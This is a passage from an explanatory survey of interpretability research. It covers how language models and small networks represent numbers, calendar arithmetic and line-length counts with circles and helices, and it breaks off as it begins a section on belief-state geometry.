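The evidence that the network works like this is unusually complete. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Nanda and colleagues halved the error by keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output that correspond to the five cosines and five sines, and removing those directions made the network do worse than uniform guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features combined through the same identities in an image generator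 trained on pictures of modular sums.

### The same circle with a different algorithm

Networks that represent numbers on a circle can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar small networks to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the *Clock*. Those with attention fixed to a constant had the same kind of circular embedding but used another method, the *Pizza*, which uses points inside the circle.

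A Pizza network averages the two points instead of rotating one by the other. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint between 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock lies at 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the correct sum. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 8 and 2 have the same midpoint as 7 and 1, although their sums differ.

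This weakness shows which method a network uses, whereas a plot of the embedding would not. A Pizza network's outputs should be less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, while the distance should not affect a Clock network's confidence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with that circle alone and 91% with three circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one more abstract procedure.

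The order in which researchers arrange the numbers can also hide a circle. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the ordering. Modulo a prime, the powers of some fixed number give every number except 0, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2 \times 6 = 3^5 = 5$. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few clean circles appear and multiplication becomes addition on them.

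### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles in how three large language models represent numbers, even though such models are not trained on remainders modulo 113 and ordinary sums do not wrap around. They tested the models on all sums $a+b$ with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

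In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 rises almost in a straight line with the number. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period, also shows peaks at 2, 5 and 10. The researchers combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation of the number $a$:

$$h_a = c\,a + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \left( p_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + q_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \right)$$

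They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, then fitted the directions $c$, $p_T$ and $q_T$ by linear regression. A line plus one circle makes a helix. Here, four circles share one line, and they call the result a generalised helix. The number 17 is 17 steps along the line, at position 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. The period-2 "circle" is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero at every whole number. They chose the period of 100 partly because that component was large and partly because people count in tens.

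"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the activation of the first number in a sum with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, then measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rises. It compares the result with copying in the different number's real activation, and with copying in only the first nine principal components of that activation, since the helix also has nine terms.

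| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of $a$ after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the circles without the line reached 6.83, while a polynomial with the same number of terms reached only 3.09, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, which suggests that the formula is not so flexible that it can fit anything.

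To check what lies between the fitted points, the researchers also fitted the period-100 circle without the ten numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. Each landed near its correct position, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is decent evidence for a smooth curve through the whole numbers, but it does not show that a point halfway between 92 and 93 represents 92.5 in the model.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add with the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices that represent the inputs $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. The helix for $a+b$ matched the last token's activation well enough to steer the output, but the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two inputs,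 so it is unclear whether the model uses the trigonometric identities, something like the Pizza method or several methods at once.

The table also shows that the helix doesn't fully capture how the models represent numbers. For division, multiplication and the small equation, nine principal components did better than the helix. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers may have a separate representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected this was because Llama uses a different type of MLP, which multiplies together two values computed from the activation.

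Circles may help a model add more accurately than a line alone would. A line fitted to GPT-J's number activations explained 99.7% of their variation, but adding numbers by adding their positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A small error along the line turns 57 into 58, whereas the period-2 circle places those two numbers on opposite sides.

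### Digits, and the mistakes they cause

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, reached a similar conclusion from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

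In one experiment, a separate linear probe for each digit of a number learned to predict the digit's position on a circle of ten points. Together, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of held-out numbers below 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was below 20% when the probes used most other bases, and below 1% when a probe placed the whole number on one large circle. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate 375 into 3, 7 and 5.

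The units-digit circle is the same as the helix's period-10 circle, but the tens-digit circle differs from the period-100 circle. On the tens-digit circle, 20 and 29 share a point and 30 is a full step away, whereas 29 and 30 are neighbours on the period-100 circle.

Changing a digit by moving its point on the circle worked only some of the time. Moving the point to the opposite side should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10, and leave the others unchanged, so doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, and a close one about half the time. An intervention along a straight number line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles have some effect, but Levy and Geva say the model may hold other copies of the number or may have passed it on before the intervention at layer 3.

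Addition errors have more than one proposed explanation. GPT-J's wrong answers were usually off by ten, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that carrying was the problem, since answers that were ten too low were no more common when the units digits added up to more than ten. They attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model reads the answer off the circles, because 10 was also the strongest period in GPT-J's output scores. For sums of several numbers, *The Shape of Addition* proposes that the model stores the carry as a continuous quantity, and that noise sometimes pushes it over the threshold to the next digit.

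### Why different models share the same periods

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers and several other kinds of language model, and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. So a peak alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

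A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from the embedding. The networks tested had about 300 million parameters each and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Probe scores ran from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. For the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, even though the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10.

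The two results are compatible because a peak measures only how far apart the groups' averages are. Suppose an embedding is a single number, $Ar + Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number of tens. The averages for different last digits differ by multiples of $A$ whatever $B$ is. A probe can tell the ten groups apart when $B$ is small, but when $B$ is large, each group spreads out so far that the groups interleave, and the probe fails even though the peak is as high as before. Fu and colleagues proved in general that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, fixed the LSTM.

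The transformer needed context to separate the groups. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn at the usual frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe performed at chance. When they gave each text the numbers from another text, the probe's score was 29. When they kept the right numbers but allowed only one per training sequence, the score was 45, so both the surrounding words and the other numbers help.

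Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same circles, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. The team trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cuts into groups of three. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, and probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect. When the sums fit in one token, no remainder is involved, and the representation varied with the optimiser and the random seed. In base 15, the model learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which is not a product of smaller coprime factors, the probes stayed at chance. The periods come from the base in which people write numbers, and decimal notation gives the model no reason to learn periods of 7 or 12.

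### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes $6+8=14$ and only then turns 14 into February. They were testing whether the model instead uses a 12-hour clock, where turning six steps from 8 (August) leads straight to 2 (February), as in the sum worked out above.

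The model's accuracy was the first hint that it might not do this arithmetic on a ring. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of questions about the hour on a 24-hour clock. Most of the errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle. When the researchers allowed intervals of up to two years, the model was always right about months if the sum was 12 or below, and right 55% of the time if it was higher. On a ring, four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January. But wording also matters. The older Llama 3 8B had correctly answered nearly all of Engels and colleagues' differently worded month questions, including those that wrap around.

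To find where the addition happens, the team used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small subspace that holds one piece of information. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns span the subspace, the method changes the activation $h_o$ from one question using the activation $h_c$ from another:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

This replaces the part inside the subspace and keeps the rest. Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the answer that the swap should produce. For example, replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should give December.

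The team could swap the starting point or the interval in this way at the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, with 93–99% success on new pairs of calendar questions. Eight dimensions were enough for months and weekdays. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but the team could now swap the answer, with 85% success for months and more than 94% for the other tasks. The model also produced the answers to plain sums such as "6+8=" at this layer.

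The team then patched between sums and calendar questions, which is the most direct test of the order of events:

- **From a sum to a calendar question.** Putting the layer-18 result of "6+8=" into any month question should produce February if the model already works with numbers there. It did so about as often as the model answers such month questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, the method worked at least 40% of the time.
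- **From a calendar question to a sum.** Putting the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Over all month questions, the predicted sum came out more than 60% of the time, if one also counts a strange echo in which the model wrote 114 instead of 14. It never wrote a month.

Two questions with the same answer also gave different numbers. March was 3 or 15, depending on the question, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a position in the year. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October" (where the correct sum is 30), patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

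Weekdays fit the pattern less well. Their sums came out four too high, as if Monday were number 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The team suggests that this is because the week has no agreed first day, and admits that it does not understand the model's numbering.

### The missing circle

Probes detected the month ring at the word "August" in every layer examined. But at the last token, where layer 18 combines the two inputs, probes did not reliably detect a ring for the answer until layers 22–25, after the model had already done the addition.

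A representation can contain a shape that the computation does not use. Engels and colleagues overwrote the starting day's position on its ring, which changed the answer. This would happen whether later layers rotate the ring or look up which day the position stands for and use a number from then on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patched sums strongly favour the lookup explanation.

The failed search for a ring is weaker evidence than the patching, because the probes covered only the top five principal components. They could have missed a fainter ring, like the one for the answer day in Mistral, but such a ring would be hard to reconcile with a model that distinguishes 3 from 15.

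### Twenty-eight neurons and an exaggerated circle

The layer contains circles, but none for the seven days or twelve months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found decimal circles in the calendar questions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through $6+8$. The period-2 circle gives 0, the period-5 circle gives $1+3=4$ and the period-10 circle gives 4. The numbers 4 and 14 share the same position on each of these three circles, but they are on opposite sides of the period-20 circle.

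Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, perform most of this computation. The researchers selected them because their output directions lie largely in the subspace for the answer to a sum. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one of the six periods as the sum grows, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The researchers then switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. The calendar results are for intervals within one cycle, and the unmodified model's scores differ slightly from those in the first test.

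| Task | Unmodified model | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |

For sums, the losses in the third column came mostly from large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. The neurons with short periods separate the right answer from nearby numbers. Two of them track only whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two moved probability to the numbers on either side of the right one.

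Llama's MLP computes each neuron's output by multiplying two separate readings of the activation. On the hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the interval. For example, one neuron's first reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its second responds to intervals such as six or eleven hours. Multiplying the two readings gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identities require. Feucht and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only Llama.

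Their steering experiment needs more caution. They used the probes from ordinary sums to turn all the relevant circles to a new total, and the model's answers to calendar questions followed on average, though answers to some, such as "three months after January", hardly changed. To get this effect, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, which they take as a sign that the circles at layer 18 may not fully control what comes later. The patching experiments do not have this problem, because they copy in values the model itself produced.

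In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026), an independent researcher, reproduced the probes and the steering on the same model. Steering worked better at five times the natural radius than at ten, with the answer matching the target 79% of the time instead of 66% on problems about months. But erasing all twelve probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy on weekdays only from 69% to 67%. New probes still found circles in what was left until Yudin had removed about 36 dimensions, which suggests that the model keeps several copies of the number. The size of the effect of erasure is uncertain, because in a second experiment on the same website, erasing the directions of freshly trained probes at layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy to about 25%. The write-up does not explain the difference.

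## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

In the arithmetic questions above, the numbers appeared in the text, as digits or as the names of months. Sometimes a language model needs a number that appears nowhere in its input, such as the number of characters since the last line break. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers work at Anthropic, which developed the model.

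### What the model has to track

In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine more characters, including the space before it. It does not fit, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

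A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on a line, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, which differ in length and carry no label giving that length. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, which it has not yet produced. In one example, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. The researchers also took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

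### A curve for the count

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. As with GPT-J's number line, a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a line. The team's early attempts with probes and patching went badly. The researchers were probing for a mixture of the count and the line width, which the model does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only at newline tokens.

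They made progress with a 10-million-latent *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE whose latents cover several layers at once. For the aluminum example, they drew an *attribution graph*, which traces how active latents excite or inhibit one another to produce an output. Two latents at the word "called" responded to character counts of about 35–55 and 45–65. The researchers also averaged the activity of every latent at each count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly, one after another, as the count increased.

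The overlap between neighbouring latents suggested that they were approximating something continuous. To check this directly, the researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variation. In the first three, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve that resembles a helix. In the next three, the curve twists in a more complicated way.

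### Why the curve bends and ripples

Suppose that all 150 points have to stay within a distance of 1 from the origin. Evenly spaced on a straight line through the centre, neighbours are 0.013 apart. Around a circle, they are 0.042 apart. A curve that ripples through more dimensions can do better still. For example, the curve

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\cos\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin 2\theta\right)$$

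also keeps every point at distance 1, and its neighbours are 0.059 apart. Each faster wave adds separation and costs two more dimensions.

A much longer straight line would also keep the counts apart, but the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the one for 1. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before most computations, which would squeeze the points back together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them perfectly, but it would take up 150 dimensions and, as with the weekdays, lose the order, so a slight miscount would do as much damage as a large one.

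Ripples leave a signature that Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*. On the curve above, the cosine similarity of two points an angle $\theta$ apart is

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

The similarity falls from 1 to −0.25 at about 104°, then climbs to 0.2 on the far side of the circle. Haiku's character-count vectors behave similarly. Their similarity is high for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts still further apart.

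The paper derives ringing from a target pattern in which each point on a circle is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all other points. Matching this pattern exactly takes many dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the slowest waves of a Fourier series, and dropping the rest produces the rebound. The researchers also ran a physical simulation that used no Fourier series. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. So crowding many ordered values into a few dimensions is enough to produce ripples, although the statistics of text can also produce them.

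### Ten latents on one curve

When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten count latents alone, the result closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. For most character counts, only two or three latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

The paper compares these latents with *place cells*, neurons in a rodent's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Latents for high counts also cover wider stretches than those for low counts, much as people and animals judge large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Haiku's representation of the count is imprecise, and a classifier trained to predict the exact count after layer 1 was typically off by five characters. With that much noise, the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap, so the curve should have no gaps like those between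 the days of the week.

Crosscoders of different sizes produced latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, which suggests that the latents don't divide the curve arbitrarily. There was some splitting, however. Of three latents that covered counts of roughly 20 to 45, one was active at any line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was about to end.

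### Adding up token lengths

Most of the counting happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1.

Gurnee and colleagues begin with an idealised head. At the start of a line it puts all its weight on the newline, which contributes nothing to the output. Every token after that takes a share $\alpha$ of the weight and contributes a vector in one fixed direction $v$, as long as the token's number of characters. After tokens of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$, the output is

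$$\alpha(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)\,v,$$

which is proportional to the count. This head runs out of weight after $1/\alpha$ tokens, and its output lies on a straight ray.

In Haiku, several attention heads estimate the number of characters in the line so far, each taking over at a different distance from the newline. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, pushing the estimate towards 5–20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its default is about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. It adjusts the estimate down if the tokens it attends to are shorter than usual and up if they are longer.

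The output of each first-layer head lies along a nearly straight line. But the heads change their output at different points in the text line, so their sum follows a curve as the count grows. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use both the first layer's estimate and the token lengths, and sharpen the curve.

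### Sensing the end of the line

At each newline token, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended, on a curve much like the one for the count. To calculate how much room is left, it has to compare a point on the count curve with a point on the width curve.

Attention can make this comparison. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a *query* and each earlier token's activation by another to get a *key*. The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more weight the head gives to that earlier token. In what the paper calls *boundary heads*, the two matrices rotate the curves so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width slightly greater than $i$. The head then gives the newline a lot of weight when the count is a little below the width. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside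 a boundary head, the best-matched pairs have a similarity close to 1, while a random head in the same layer shows almost no relation between counts and widths. The same rotation works for any width because it moves the whole curve.

A character count represented as a single number along a straight line could not be used to detect when the count matches the line width, because the product of the two grows with both and has no peak where they are equal.

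Boundary heads work together, usually about three in a layer. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 characters remaining, so its output alone can't distinguish the two cases. The others apply different offsets, and the sum of three heads traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variation. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that there had to be more, because one head could not produce enough curvature. The latents that respond to the remaining distance resemble *boundary cells*, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

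### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining, $r$, and the length of the next token, $\ell$, vary along nearly perpendicular directions. Each pair of values has its own position on a plane, and the straight line $r = \ell$ separates tokens that fit from tokens that do not, so one linear measurement is enough for the model to determine whether the next token fits.

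The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position where the line should break and one where it should not, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next token. The mechanism seems to depend only on the most likely next word, since Haiku does not systematically shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit.

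This last step is the least complete part of the account. Words made of several tokens must need another mechanism, which the researchers did not find. They also did not establish how Haiku forms a single estimate of the width from several earlier lines of slightly different lengths.

### Interventions and visual illusions

When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six-dimensional count subspace in an early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. Erasing directions can also remove unrelated features that share them. They consider this less of a risk here because the count is almost always active, and superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

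They also changed the count in the aluminum example, where the word "aluminum" with its space and a full stop needs ten characters. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$. Making this swap in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar swap in the two dimensions for characters remaining also controlled the newline.

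One test used the counting heads' attention patterns to produce what the paper calls "visual illusions". Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the one before it. In *git diffs*, which list changes to computer code, they instead attend to the string `@@`, a marker after which a line count might sensibly restart. When the researchers put `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it there too, and Haiku's newline prediction failed.

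The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most reduced the newline's probability moderately and left it as the top prediction. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly code delimiters such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to reduce its probability more. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked Haiku which of two lines was shorter. Adding `@@` to a line made Haiku pick it as the shorter one, unless the part after the `@@` was longer than the other line, as expected if the count restarts at the marker. This is strong evidence for this account of the heads, because hardly anyone would have guessed such a failure from Haiku's ordinary behaviour.

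### The complexity tax

Latents and curves both describe the same computation accurately, apart from reconstruction error, but the description with curves is much shorter. A boundary head described with latents is a table of how strongly each count latent at the current token interacts with each width latent at the newline, so ten latents of each kind would give 100 entries per head. Described with curves, the head performs one rotation with a small offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of the latent description a *complexity tax*. They consider any true and understandable description of a model's computation a considerable achievement, but say that someone who stops at the latents may understand the model "in a needlessly complicated way".

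The curve has limitations too. To draw it, the researchers had to know that the relevant quantity was the number of characters since the last newline, which they learned from the latents. Dozens of latents at first seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their separate roles became clear only on synthetic text with controlled line widths. Other parts of the task, such as choosing the word "aluminum", involve no obvious quantity to arrange along a curve, so the paper describes them only in terms of latents. The argument for using curves is therefore strongest for steps that handle a known, ordered quantity. The researchers call for methods that would find such shapes automatically.

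### The same curve in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) of T-Tech looked for the character count in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where the line should break. For selected models, they then fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer.

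| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all Gemma-3 sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

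Model size alone does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the newlines right, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, particularly how much wrapped text they contain, but they did not test this. Probe quality is also a poor guide to behaviour. Pythia-160m had a slightly better probe than Pythia-410m but got little more than half as many newlines right.

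The models with good probes also had a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's. It was usually clearest in a later layer than in Haiku and fit in about three dimensions instead of six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top three components at layer 5 held 97.1% of the variation. T-Tech reports that the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-2. This is probably not a repeating period like those of the number helix, because the count in these tests never went past 150.

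The sparse latents also looked similar to Haiku's. In publicly available SAEs for Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2, the 20 latents that varied most with position peaked at positions spread across nearly the whole line. For example, one Llama latent peaked near character 62. In Llama and Gemma-2, the space spanned by a selection of these latents contained almost the entire curve. This result is weaker than the one for Haiku, where the latents' own activity was enough to rebuild the curve.

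To label these latents automatically, a language model reads passages in which each one is active and describes what the passages have in common. Sinii and Balagansky found that these labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position. A latent that responds about 62 characters into a line can be active on almost any word, so the words themselves reveal little about what it does. Plotting its activity against the character count makes the pattern obvious, but researchers would only think to make that plot if they already suspected that the count matters.

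### Does Llama use its curve?

Sinii and Balagansky did not test whether these models use the curve. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in the Goodfire study *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by erasing the three principal components that hold the curve at layer 5. On lines of 150 characters, this increased the average error in the model's line breaks from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Erasing three random directions made no difference, and erasing the three directions that their probes used to read the helix made little difference at widths up to 150. A direction that is good for reading a feature is not always one in which the model stores it, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed earlier.

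They then retrained a small add-on to the model so that the activations moved towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. For line widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. The helical shape contributed little of this gain, since training a single probe to give the right count lowered the error to 7.9. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must come from other changes the training caused. Shape mattered more when Todd and colleagues applied the method to month arithmetic. Ideal circles raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, while evenly spaced points on a line raised it to 61%.

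The boundary heads have a counterpart in a larger Llama model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set number of words. Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the sentence neared its end. The same heads also worked with lengths the prompt never stated. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would be about the same length, and it stored that length at the closing marks of the first two. When the researchers replaced the activations at these marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end sooner.

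Inside these heads, as in Haiku, the curve for the target length lines up with the curve for the current position, and the curves show ringing. This extends the finding to a different model and task, but it is not an independent replication, because two of the three researchers also led the Haiku study. Dunefsky and colleagues then searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output signalled that an end was near. They found this signal in tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences and the cells of plain-text tables. They chose these examples by hand, so it is unclear how much of the heads' activity is counting of this kind.

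## Probabilities and relations inferred from the input

Besides the character count, a model may have to infer how likely each explanation of its input is, or which relations between words hold only in the current prompt. Probabilities are a good test of whether the space between observed points is meaningful because, unlike weekdays, they vary continuously. A small change in the input may change the correct probability from 0.6 to 0.65.

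### Belief states

A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random between a few states and emits symbols. An observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process with three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

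An ideal observer who knows these rules can keep a probability for each state. These three numbers are the observer's *belief state*. They add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre for complete ignorance. When symbol $x$ appears, the belief $\eta$ (a row of three numbers) becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

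Entry $i,j$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $x$. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the new values in the denominator, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1.

Suppose the observer starts at the centre, with a probability of 1/3 for each state, and sees A. Weighting each state by its chance of emitting A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may then change state, which changes the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the next symbol is B, the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, which gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). Dividing by their sum gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B had come before A, the result would have been (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because more recent symbols affect the belief more.

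Each A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one that reaches into the corner for state 1, and B and C do the same for the other two corners. After one symbol, the belief must lie in one of three smaller triangles. After two symbols, it must lie in one of nine still smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs the observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller and smaller distorted copies of itself.

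### The fractal in a transformer

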